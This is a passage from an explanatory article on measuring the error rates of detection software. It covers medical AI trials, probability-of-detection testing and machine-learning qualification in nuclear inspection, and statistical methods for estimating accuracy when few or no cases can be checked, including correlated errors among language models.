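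Random assignment also allows a check on the assumption, because weak hearts should have been about equally common among flagged patients in both groups. But among those who had an ultrasound, 34% in the software group had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20% in the comparison group. The same software flagged patients in both groups, so the doctors must have chosen different patients to scan. Tsai and colleagues found that doctors who saw the alerts consulted cardiologists about more of the flagged patients, and suggest that this led to better-chosen scans. The 34% therefore reflects both the software and the doctors' choices, and another hospital may not get the same result by buying the software alone.

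Ahmed and colleagues suggest that an unflagged ECG could reasonably rule out a seriously weak heart, because more than 95% of unflagged patients in the trials did not have one. But low ejection fractions were rare among all the patients, so that percentage could be high even if the software missed many cases. Across both groups of the Taiwanese trial, the software failed to flag 46 of the 175 patients who were newly diagnosed. That count includes only patients who had a heart scan, so there may have been more misses.

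The cleanest solution is to give everyone the reference test. Adedinsewo and colleagues did this for the software group at the first visit, mainly to validate the software. The stethoscope software flagged 22 of the 23 women with an ejection fraction below 50%, along with 18% of the women without one. The newer version of the 12-lead software flagged 14 of 20, or 70%; its total is smaller because it rejected a few recordings as too poor. With the ultrasound cut-off lowered to 35% or less, the same software had flagged 12 of 14, or 86%. Its developers had trained it to find values below 40%, so it tended to miss the mild cases. With so few cases, each of these percentages is rough, but none is skewed by who got the ultrasound. When testing everyone costs too much, the next best option is to test a random sample of the unflagged, large enough to contain some missed cases.

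### When a false alarm comes true

*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) discusses patients whom ECG software flagged although their ultrasound was normal. In the study that introduced the Mayo Clinic software, those patients were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. Some patients whom other software wrongly flagged for a narrowed heart valve also went on to develop one. So a flag that counts as a false alarm when checked against a current ultrasound can count as an early warning when checked against one taken years later.

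This may be real, but a maker can also excuse any false alarm as a disease that hasn't appeared yet. To test the claim, researchers should fix the reference test and the deadline before they start. They should compare flagged and unflagged patients who all had a normal first ultrasound, and give both groups the same number of later ones. Otherwise the flagged patients may have more disease on record only because doctors checked them more often.

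### Cancer risk in a normal mammogram

Some software exists only to make predictions of this kind. Mirai, a publicly available model, estimates from a mammogram the chance of breast cancer over the next one to five years. In 2025 the FDA authorized Clairity Breast, the first product to estimate five-year risk from an ordinary 2D screening mammogram. In November 2026 DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for Mammo Risk, which does the same for 3D mammograms. According to the announcement, carried in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026), American doctors will get a billing code for such products in January 2027. The code is meant to track their use and help collect evidence, which may inform later payment decisions.

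Nobody will know until late 2031 whether a five-year prediction made in November 2026 was accurate. Developers therefore test on old mammograms with known outcomes, but these come from older machines, which can change the results.

Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, used 20,187 Swedish screening examinations from 2008 to 2016, all from Hologic machines. In 524 cases, the screening led to a cancer diagnosis within 60 days. Another 217 women had an interval cancer, defined here as a cancer diagnosed between 60 days and two years after a screening that did not find it. They tested four models on both cancer detection and risk estimation. Two were built to detect cancers in an image, and the other two, Mirai and Transpara Risk, were built to estimate risk.

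The table shows results for the harder task of finding interval cancers among examinations that radiologists had passed as clear. The last column gives the share of these cancers that each model flagged at a cut-off that also flagged 10% of the women who stayed free of cancer.

| Model | Built for | AUC | Interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara Risk | Risk | 0.81 | 50% |
| Transpara Detection | Detection | 0.76 | 41% |
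| Mirai | Risk | 0.76 | 34% |
| RSNA Detection | Detection | 0.72 | 37% |
| Breast density alone | Reference | 0.64 | 20% |

Software built to detect cancers predicted later ones about as well as Mirai did, probably because some of the later cancers were already there. Transpara Risk combines the detection score with breast density and a score for tissue texture. Both Transpara models flagged 84 of the 217 interval cancers, and the risk model flagged only 24 that the detection model had not. Both missed 104, or 48%.

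A cancer diagnosis 18 months later can confirm that a high score was justified without showing what the software detected. The software may have responded to a tumour that the radiologists overlooked, to one too faint for anyone to see, or to tissue in which a tumour had yet to form. The difference matters for treatment because a doctor can look for an existing tumour with an MRI scan straight away, but won't find one that has yet to form.

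Wang and colleagues also used a dataset that deliberately includes many cancers, with a diagnosis within two years after 3.7% of examinations. This works for comparing how well models rank women, but it inflates the positive predictive value. If instead 2 in 1,000 women with a clear mammogram had an interval cancer, meaning one that appears before the next screening, Transpara Risk would flag about 101 of the 1,000, and one of them would have the cancer. A programme that sent all the flagged women for MRI would scan about 100 women for each interval cancer among them, and would still miss half of all interval cancers.

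### A group's risk and one woman's diagnosis

A risk model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict whether any particular woman will develop cancer. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 women will develop breast cancer within five years. One model assigns every woman a risk of 2%. Another assigns 1,000 women a risk of 8% and the other 9,000 a risk of 1.3%. In the first group 80 women develop cancer, and in the second 120 do. Both models are calibrated, since the frequencies match the stated probabilities. A woman in the smaller group gets 2% from one model and 8% from the other, and neither figure is wrong. The second model is more useful because it better separates women at higher risk from those at lower risk.

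As with any stated probability, the 8% can be tested only against outcomes across a group, and the test is slow and imprecise. Among 1,000 women with a true risk of 8%, chance could easily produce anywhere from about 63 to 97 cancers. A clinic with 100 such women should expect 8 cancers but could easily see 3 or 13, so its own records are weak evidence of whether the software is still calibrated there. The comparison is also distorted if acting on the scores prevents some cancers.

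A calibrated group risk is enough for some decisions. The threshold formula requires only a probability, so an 8% risk may well justify a yearly MRI, but not telling the woman that the software has found something. If the MRI shows a tumour and a biopsy confirms it, the biopsy gives her a verified individual finding. If the MRI is clear, she probably has no sizeable tumour now, but her five-year risk may still be higher than average.

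### Expert panels

When there is no good test and no time to wait, researchers often ask several experts to judge each case and treat the majority view as the truth. This works for questions that experts can answer from the image or trace alone, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a shadow. The majority vote evens out individual mistakes and differences in strictness, and the number of split votes shows how vague the question is.

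A panel cannot confirm findings that its members cannot see. Suppose cardiologists look at the ECGs of 100 people with weak hearts and recognize 60 of them, while software flags 90, including the same 60. If we treat the panel's answers as correct, the software's other 30 correct flags count as false alarms. Software that copied all of the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Adding panel members would not help, because they all learned to read ECGs in much the same way and will tend to miss the same patients.

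A panel is a better check when it has information that the software did not have. Some conditions, such as heart failure, have no single decisive test, so doctors diagnose them from symptoms, blood tests, scans and the response to treatment. A panel with the full record, including the following months, can be a reasonable reference standard for software that had only the first day's ECG. The research staff in Taiwan who sorted cardiac arrests by cause worked roughly this way.

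Later information can also mislead a panel. Radiologists who know where a tumour appeared will often find a hint of it on the earlier mammogram, even if no reader could fairly have been expected to act on it at the time. To measure how often panel members find such hints where no tumour followed, researchers can mix in earlier mammograms from women who stayed healthy, without telling the panel which are which. The panel should also vote before seeing the software's output, because knowing what the software flagged can influence the votes and make agreement with it weaker evidence that it was right.

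## Proving that an inspection finds hidden flaws

Engineers can test a metal inspection on defects they made themselves, an option doctors lack. A workshop cracks or notches a piece of steel and records the location, and an inspector searches for the flaw without knowing where it is. The workshop's record, made before the inspection starts, serves as the reference standard.

Besides ultrasonic testing, the inspector can use other methods that don't damage the part. In eddy-current testing, a coil drives small electric currents through the metal, which a crack disturbs. An X-ray image shows a flaw as a faint change in brightness, because the rays pass through less metal there.

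### Planted flaws and cut-up parts

A planted flaw can be a cheap saw cut, a narrower notch burned by an electrical discharge, or, most realistically, a real fatigue crack grown by repeated heating and cooling. Inspectors may study the test blocks beforehand in an open trial but not in a blind one, which also allows a fair comparison between teams. Leskelä's *Improvement of ultrasonic testing of dissimilar metal welds* describes a series of blind and open trials that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) organised with partners from five other countries.

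The workshop's record can be wrong, because a crack may grow deeper than intended or at another angle. Cutting the block open afterwards shows the crack's actual depth and angle. Slides from a pipeline study for PHMSA, the US pipeline safety agency, list the flaws in a set of test welds both as specified and as found by destructive testing.

Engineers can also cut up retired parts to study flaws that grew in service, which workshops cannot fully reproduce. But few retired parts contain such flaws. If an operator cuts open only the parts that an inspection flagged, verification bias returns, because nobody finds the cracks in the parts that passed.

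If inspectors don't plant flaws in a part or cut it open, the reference standard is usually another inspector's opinion. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) reports a test of flaw-detection software on 18 full scans of reactor fuel channels, the tubes that hold the fuel. The flaws were real, but the researchers took a human analyst's markings as the truth, so the test could not reveal a flaw that both the analyst and the software missed.

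### The detection curve

Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, given as a function of the flaw's size, a. When inspectors record only hits and misses, a common model is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

Suppose an inspection finds 10% of cracks that are 1 mm long, 50% of those at 2 mm and 90% of those at 4 mm. At 1 mm, ln a is zero, so b0 is the logarithm of the odds of detection, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. At 2 mm the odds are even, so b0 + b1 ln 2 = 0, and b1 = 2.197/0.693 = 3.17. At 4 mm, b0 + b1 ln 4 = −2.197 + 3.17 × 1.386 = 2.197, which matches the 90% detection rate. On this curve, every doubling of the length multiplies the odds of detection by nine.

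| Crack length | Odds of a hit against a miss | POD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |
| 1 mm | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 mm | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 mm | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 8 mm | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

In a real trial nobody knows the curve beforehand, so analysts estimate it by finding the b0 and b1 that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook for aircraft engineers, warns that cracks so large that everyone finds them, or so small that everyone misses them, add little information. If every crack found is larger than every crack missed, the calculation has no solution. A good trial therefore needs many cracks of the sizes that inspectors sometimes find and sometimes miss.

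Some instruments, including many eddy-current systems, record the strength of the signal as well. Analysts can then fit a line relating signal strength to crack size, and use the scatter around it to calculate how often the signal from a crack of a given size will exceed the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the probability of detection at every size but produces more false calls (false alarms).

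Engineers usually want one number from the curve. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* defines a90 as the crack size with a POD of 90%, which is 4 mm in the example. Because a trial can only estimate a90, engineers use an upper 95% confidence bound on it, written a90/95. If many teams repeated the trial with fresh cracks, about 95% of their bounds would lie above the true a90. In the example, the bound would typically be around 5.6 mm with 60 cracks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 8 mm, and around 4.7 mm with 240 cracks.

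Even when an inspection finds no cracks, an aircraft engineer assumes that the part has one of size a90/95, calculates how long it would take to grow to a dangerous size, and schedules the next inspection before then.

### Twenty-nine out of 29

According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), NASA requires a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence for metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crew. Inspectors can show this by testing 40 to 60 flaws of varied sizes and fitting a curve to the results or, more cheaply, by testing at least 29 flaws of a single target size.

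The number 29 comes from asking how easily an inadequate inspection could pass by luck. If the true POD is 90%, the chance of finding every crack is

0.9²⁸ = 0.052 for 28 cracks, and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 for 29

With a lower POD the chance is smaller still. So 29 is the smallest number at which a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time if the POD were 90% or worse. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 cracks, because the chance of finding at least 45 of them is

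0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048

Two misses require 61 cracks, and three require 75.

The organisers have to choose the number of allowed misses before the trial. AFGROW says that a team that finds 28 of 29 cracks must continue with at least 17 more, for a total of 46. But a team that continues only because it missed one gets two chances to pass. An inspection with a POD of exactly 90% then passes 4.7% of the time at the first stage and another 2.5% at the second, or 7.2% altogether, more than the 5% the rule is supposed to allow.

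Good inspections also often fail this test. An inspection with a POD of 97.6% has only about a one in two chance of finding all 29 flaws. An inspection company can improve its chances by choosing a larger target flaw, but then it has proved less. *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration* (Koshti, 2017) describes how to design the test so that the flaws are as small as possible while the chances of passing and of false calls remain acceptable.

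The 29 also have to be different cracks, since 29 looks at one crack reveal little about the others. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks, and five inspectors examined all of them twice, about a week apart. The researchers used a model to estimate how deep each crack would have to be for each inspector to just notice it. That depth varied between cracks with a standard deviation of about 15 microns, compared with 4 between inspectors and 2 between repeated looks. Two cracks of equal depth can therefore have very different chances of detection, while a second look at a crack by the same person usually gives the same answer.

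### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test shows only that inspectors can find the kinds of flaw in the test blocks. Xia and colleagues point out that a tight crack that is easy to see can become invisible when it is tilted a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam. Inspectors who find 29 open notches facing the beam have not shown that they can find such a crack. A different alloy often requires a new study too.

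The pass also does not limit false calls unless the trial includes places without flaws. Koshti and colleagues note that an inspector who calls everything a flaw has a POD of 100%. NASA requires a measured false-call rate but sets no maximum. The guidebook's example is a rate of at most 1%, shown with 95% confidence. Proving this by counting alone takes 299 clean places with no false calls, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The guidebook's method needs only 40 to 60 clean measurements because it uses signal strengths and assumes that they follow a known distribution. Because flaws are rare, even a 1% rate can produce far more false calls than true ones.

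Changes in equipment, even ones that look minor, can also invalidate the result. When Xia and colleagues first let inspectors adjust how the screen displayed the X-ray's shades of grey, the inspectors missed far more flaws, and the researchers had to repeat the viewing with fixed settings. The test result may therefore no longer apply after a plant replaces its monitors or viewing software.

People may also perform differently in a test than in a plant at night. PNNL, a US national laboratory that does research for the NRC, links working conditions to an incident at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant. It suggests a distraction-free room and a second, independent reading of the data.

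The nuclear industry rarely has enough realistic test blocks to prove an inspection's reliability just by counting the flaws it finds. Under the approach set out by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), inspection companies run practical trials on a limited number of flaws, mostly the hardest ones they can justify. They also write a "technical justification" that uses physics and modelling to extend the result to other flaws. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, note that the process generally ends in a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection, rather than in a probability of detection (POD).

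### What machine learning changes

The physical argument is about the echo, so it works less well for software that has learned to interpret echoes. An engineer can show that one crack will be the hardest to detect because it reflects the least sound, but the software may miss an easier crack that is unlike its training examples. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore says the case for such software will probably depend more on experiments. It suggests also treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases.

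ENIQ distinguishes four uses of software: checking a human's completed analysis, alerting a human who still reads everything, selecting the parts a human reads, and working alone. It concludes that all four need qualification. Even software that only checks completed work may influence people who know its results. In May 2026 ENIQ added this guidance to the list of recommended practices in the fifth issue of its general methodology.

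Real flaws are too scarce to train most systems. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a way to make many artificial examples from a few real recordings. Software can copy the echo of a real crack, alter it and insert it into a recording of clean metal. Engineers call the result a virtual flaw. A simulator such as the one Xia and colleagues used calculates the whole image from physics. Their simulator agreed with laboratory measurements of film density to within about 2%, but the cracks in their study were simple notches like those that workshops make. They note that flaws from ageing are more irregular.

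ENIQ asks developers to use separate data for training, for monitoring the training and for the final qualification. If they make a thousand virtual flaws by altering copies of one real crack, and put some in the training set and others in the qualification set, the software can pass by recognizing a crack it was trained on. To prevent this, developers have to divide the original cracks between the sets before making any copies.

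For the practical trial, ENIQ recommends a single blind test instead of the usual open and blind tests. To pass, the software may have to detect every flaw at or above the target size. The test can also include smaller flaws, which the software doesn't have to find, to show how much margin it has.

The software must also stop learning before qualification. A developer can train a second copy on new inspection data, but inspectors may not use its results until a new version has qualified. ENIQ expects the frozen version to perform in the plant as it did in the test. Frozen software gives the same output for the same data, but ENIQ warns that it will perform worse on data unlike its training data. ENIQ allows a company to skip new practical trials if the software has already been used in a similar setting and the company can show that the incoming data have not changed.

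### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial system for the NRC. The system, made by the Finnish company Trueflaw, reads ultrasonic scans of welds that join two different metals. It found 92.5% of the planted flaws, with 95% bounds of 81% and 99%, and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 0.44, so 56% of its calls were false, or about 47 false calls alongside 37 true ones. The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44%, which must have a different denominator. Under the counting rule, a test with three misses needs at least 75 flaws to prove a 90% POD.

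Elen also reports, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, that an updated version found every flaw but made more false calls. The update changed both error rates within months, which is a good reason to require requalification. But retesting on the same blocks is fair only if nobody has used the first version's misses to adjust the second. Test blocks are expensive, so operators have a strong reason to reuse them and to withhold detailed results from the developer.

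The same slides describe research models that Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained on a steel plate with four saw cuts. One of them missed all 128 flaw images from a pipe section with three fatigue cracks, but its accuracy was still 73% because it made no false calls on 352 clean images. On another pipe section, with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts, a model trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flaw images, again without false calls. The hundreds of flaw images came from only three flaws in the first section and seven in the second.

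Fatigue cracks in themselves therefore do not explain the complete failure. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, found that models trained on saw cuts can also perform well on other flaws unless something else interferes, such as having to inspect through the weld. A model may also learn a feature of the test block unrelated to flaws, and detecting this requires a different kind of test.

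The Oak Ridge failure also weakens ENIQ's suggestion that a rising false-call rate should be an early warning that the software is processing unfamiliar data. ENIQ reasons that an inspection offers far more chances for false calls than for misses, but in the Oak Ridge example the software missed every flaw while its false-call rate stayed at zero.

The software was first used in a qualified inspection in June 2025, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden. ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* names the developers as Trueflaw and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. The software screened ultrasonic data from the openings in the reactor's lid that control equipment passes through. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), it had to find every flaw in a blind test before the human analysts could begin their part, and everyone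 who took the test with its help passed. Ringhals had no test blocks, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish qualification body approved them.

In earlier field trials, the software flagged about 3% of the data. An analyst normally reads the equivalent of four miles of recordings per reactor lid, so the software would leave roughly 190 metres to read, in which the signs of a flaw may take up six millimetres. This large saving depends on the software clearing the other 97% correctly. EPRI's account of the blind test reports "100% detection" but does not give the number of flaws or the false-call rate, so readers cannot calculate a lower bound on the detection rate. Lindgren argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, an article on US Air Force research, that engineering decisions need such bounds.

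At Ringhals, the analysts at first reread all the data, and within several days they were confident that the software was missing nothing. But real flaws are so rare that a few days of data may contain none, in which case even poor software would miss nothing, so the blind test is much better evidence. In the United States, PNNL (2026) was still evaluating an AI screening tool in June 2026.

### What medicine can copy

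Hospitals can use the same sample-size arithmetic. The stethoscope software in the Nigerian trial flagged 22 of 23 women with a weak heart. By the method behind the 29-of-29 rule, that result supports only a claim that sensitivity is at least 81%, with 95% confidence. Medical studies could also plot the detection rate against disease severity, since a single sensitivity figure depends on how many mild cases the study included. Freezing the software, keeping the qualification data from the developer and retesting after updates make as much sense in a hospital as in a power plant.

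Medical researchers cannot plant disease in people the way flaws are planted in test blocks, because giving someone heart disease would be unethical. They have to find patients who already have the condition, and imperfect reference tests and selective testing affect whom they find. A test block can also stand in for a weld because both are made to the same drawing, whereas every patient is different.

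So far, researchers can use virtual flaws to test the detection of only some medical conditions. They can insert a simulated tumour into a clean mammogram because radiologists know roughly what tumours look like, but nobody can yet say exactly which changes to an ECG would simulate a weak heart. A model could generate realistic ECGs, but a test on them would mostly measure whether that model and the one being tested had learned the same pattern.

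Medicine has one advantage over trials on test blocks, which is that a study can give the reference test to everyone who comes through a clinic. It can then measure how common the condition is among those patients and the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. A trial on test blocks can't provide these figures for flaws in service, because the workshop decides how many flaws to plant.

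## Estimating error rates when few or no cases can be checked

Workshops have a record of every flaw they plant, and a hospital can give everyone in a study an ultrasound, but other users have much less to check against. A government that looks for crop burning by satellite may have surveyors for only a few hundred of 100,000 fields, or for none in the region that matters. Dell and Rambachan distinguish three situations: people can check a random sample of their own cases, they can check nothing, or they have confirmed cases only from another place or time.

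### When people can check a random sample

Suppose software flags 8.0% of 100,000 satellite images as showing a burned field. The prevalence, meaning the share of fields that really were burned, may be higher or lower, because the software misses some burned fields and wrongly flags others. Surveyors therefore visit 400 fields chosen at random. They score a missed burned field as +1, a false flag as −1 and a correct output as 0. If they find 14 missed fields and 8 false flags, the scores add up to +6, and the mean error is 6/400, or +1.5 percentage points. Then

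corrected estimate = mean prediction + mean error in the sample = 8.0% + 1.5% = 9.5%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a 95% interval for this estimate:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the predictions ÷ N)

Here n is the 400 checked fields and N is the 100,000 images. The variance of the errors is 22/400 − 0.015², or about 0.055, and the variance of the predictions is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. The interval is 9.5% ± 2.3 points, or about 7.2% to 11.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 visits, so buying more images would barely narrow the interval.

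The surveyors could also ignore the software and count the burned fields in their sample. If the software had flagged 32 of the 400, then 38 were burned, which is again 9.5%, but with a wider interval of ± 2.9 points. The software helps because the surveyors can use it to tell when they have drawn an unlucky sample. If they had drawn only 28 flagged fields, and the software had made the same errors, their count would have given 8.5%, but the corrected estimate would still have been 9.5%.

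How much the software helps depends on how often it is wrong, even if the mean error is the same. Throughout the table, the mean error is +1.5 points and the number of flagged fields is 32.

| Missed fields | False flags | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate with best weighting | Count of burned fields alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | ± 1.6 | ± 1.5 | ± 2.9 |
| 14 | 8 | ± 2.3 | ± 2.2 | ± 2.9 |
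| 26 | 20 | ± 3.3 | ± 2.8 | ± 2.9 |

In the last row, the software is so poor that the plain correction does worse than ignoring the software's output. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving poor predictions less weight. In the middle row, the 400 visits combined in the best way with the software's output give about as precise an estimate as 700 visits alone, according to a formula that Dell and Rambachan quote.

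Poor software widens the interval but does not make it wrong, which is the method's main advantage for people who cannot inspect how the software works. Dell and Rambachan write that a couple of hundred careful checks are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the software is reasonably accurate, but that advice is about estimating prevalence. Estimating how many true cases the software misses usually takes far more checks. In the example, the software flagged only 24 of the 38 burned fields in the sample, so its estimated sensitivity is 63%, with an interval from roughly 47% to 77%.

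The method requires random selection. If surveyors visit only fields near a road, and farmers far from roads burn smaller patches that the software tends to miss, the correction will be too small. Surveyors can give some fields a higher chance of selection, such as those where the software's confidence was lowest, as long as they know each field's chance. A field with a 1 in 50 chance then counts 50 times, the same weighting that corrects verification bias. Weighting cannot correct for fields that had no chance of selection.

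The developer must not have trained the software on the 400 checked fields, or its errors there will be unusually small. The surveyors' records must also be accurate. If a surveyor arrives after the farmer has ploughed and records a burned field as unburned, the correction carries that mistake into the estimate for all 100,000 fields.

### When several tests exist but no truth

Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the error rates of several tests applied to the same cases, even when nobody can establish the truth for any case. Their method uses only the pattern of agreement among the tests. It is called a latent-class model because the true class of each case is latent, or unobserved. With two classes, such as flawed and sound, it is the same as a model that Hui and Walter described in 1980, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020).

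Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results, from three flags to none. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so they provide seven separate equations. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence p, three sensitivities (s) and three false-positive rates (f), where the false-positive rate is the share of sound parts that a test flags. One of the equations is

share of parts with three flags = p × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

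and the other six have the same form. Two tests would give only three equations for five unknowns.

The equations always have a second solution that swaps the flawed and sound parts. Analysts exclude it by assuming that each test flags flawed parts more often than sound ones, which Dell and Rambachan consider a mild assumption. The multiplication in the equation is harder to justify because it requires conditional independence, meaning that among flawed parts, and separately among sound ones, an error by one test doesn't change the probability that another test errs.

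Suppose 100 of 1,000 parts have a flaw, and 30 of these flaws are invisible to all three tests, perhaps because the cracks are tightly closed. Each test finds 98% of the other 70 flaws and gives no false alarms. About 66 parts then get three flags, four get two and 930 get none. The model estimates that there are 70 flaws and that each test has a sensitivity of about 98%, when there are actually 100 flaws and each test finds 69% of them.

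No one could detect this mistake from the flags, because the 30 invisible flaws look exactly like the 900 sound parts. A fourth test would not help if it missed the same 30. The model can also count flaws that don't exist, as when the shape of a weld produces an echo that all three tests flag as a crack.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses a dataset where this can be checked. Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not, and experts had judged 65% of the texts toxic. If the models' errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same 4.5% of the toxic texts (the product of their miss rates, 0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655). In fact, all three missed 14.2%. Solving the seven equations with the published counts gives a prevalence of 51% instead of 65%, and a sensitivity for GPT-4 of 97% instead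 of 80%. This solution reproduces the counts exactly, so an analyst without the experts' labels would have had no warning that the estimates were wrong.

### How often AI models fail together

Those three models are old, but better models do not seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Models with the same developer or architecture also tend to make the same mistakes, but some similarities have no known cause. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

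Majority voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

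Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be more alike than those of perception systems. There is less evidence on perception systems, but it also suggests that different models' errors are correlated. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of different models trained on the same data, including image classifiers. In the mammogram study by Wang and colleagues, the two Transpara models missed 104 of the same interval cancers, compared with about 64 if their errors had been independent. The larger overlap is not very surprising, since one of the models uses the other's score.

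Using a person as one of the tests doesn't guarantee independence either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a finding that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The paper proposes having clinicians and software judge the same cases and counting how often both are wrong, which is only possible where a reference standard is available.

Medical statisticians have long known that tests can fail on the same cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: the tests measure the same substance, or they all detect severe disease better than mild disease. Small cracks and faint tumours cause the same problem as mild disease, even for tests that work in completely different ways.

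The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming conditional independence biases the results, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That advantage depends on how the tests fail. In the example with 30 invisible flaws, the latent-class model gives 70 flaws, barely more than the 69 or so from treating the first test as the truth.

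Some models allow for dependence between tests. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes two common kinds, one that adds terms for tests that tend to agree and another that adds a hidden quantity, such as severity, that affects several tests at once. Both add unknowns, and three tests already give only seven equations for seven unknowns. Four tests give 15 equations for nine unknowns, which leaves room for six more. But four tests form six pairs, and each pair can be correlated among the flawed parts and also among the sound ones, which makes 12 possible correlations. So the analyst has to decide which tests are related from knowledge of how they work. Engineers may know enough to do this for ultrasound and X-rays, but hardly for two neural networks.

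### Giving bounds instead of one number

Chen and colleagues show that if nothing is known about the errors, every prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the results. The tests might all be responding to something unrelated to the flaws, in which case flawed and sound parts would produce the same patterns of flags. Chen and colleagues therefore use evidence from outside, such as a validation study, to set minimum values for a test's accuracy. If a test flags a share m of all cases, and has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, then

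(m + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ m / a

The upper limit holds because the test flags at least a share a of the true cases, and these flags cannot exceed m. The lower limit holds because non-cases can account for only a limited number of the flags.

In the example with 1,000 parts, 7% have at least one flag. Suppose a blind trial has shown that the three tests together find at least 60% of flaws and that false alarms are negligible. The prevalence is then between 7% and 11.7%, a range that includes the true 10%. But if the trial didn't include tightly closed cracks, the 60% may be too high, and the true prevalence could be above 11.7%.

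Dell and Rambachan also recommend reporting how far an assumption can fail before the conclusion changes. If the plant can accept up to 12% flawed parts, the batch passes as long as the tests find at least 7/12, or 58%, of the flaws. An engineer can argue about whether the tests find that share more easily than about whether three tests are conditionally independent.

For the toxic texts, the bounds are 50% to 71%, or 47% to 74% after allowing for uncertainty in the measured error rates. These are wide but include the true 65%. GPT-4's results alone give the same bounds, so adding the two less accurate models did not narrow them. If someone had saved only the number of flags for each text, not which model gave them, the bounds would have been 35% to 73%. Anyone who runs several systems should therefore keep each one's results separately.

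### When the confirmed cases come from elsewhere

Suppose surveyors visited many fields in another region, where 30% of fields had been burned. The software flagged 80% of the burned fields there and 10% of the others. In the new region it flags 17% of the fields, and nobody has visited any of them. To estimate the share of burned fields in the new region, an analyst has to assume that something about the software is the same in both regions. Dell and Rambachan describe two such assumptions.

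*Measurement stability* means that the error rates stay the same, so a burned field still has an 80% chance of a flag and an unburned one a 10% chance. Then

17% = 80% × p + 10% × (1 − p), so p = (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 10%

*Outcome stability* means that a flag still means the same thing, so a flagged field is as likely to be burned as before, and so is an unflagged one. Out of every 1,000 fields in the old region, the software flagged 240 burned fields and 70 unburned ones, so 77.4% of flagged fields were burned. It left 690 unflagged, of which 60, or 8.7%, were burned. Then

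p = 17% × 77.4% + 83% × 8.7% = about 20%

The same data therefore lead to two estimates, one twice the other. Predictive values depend on prevalence, so both assumptions can hold only if prevalence hasn't changed. If farmers in the new region had burned no fields and the error rates held, the software would still flag 10% of the fields, and an analyst who assumed outcome stability would report that 16% were burned.

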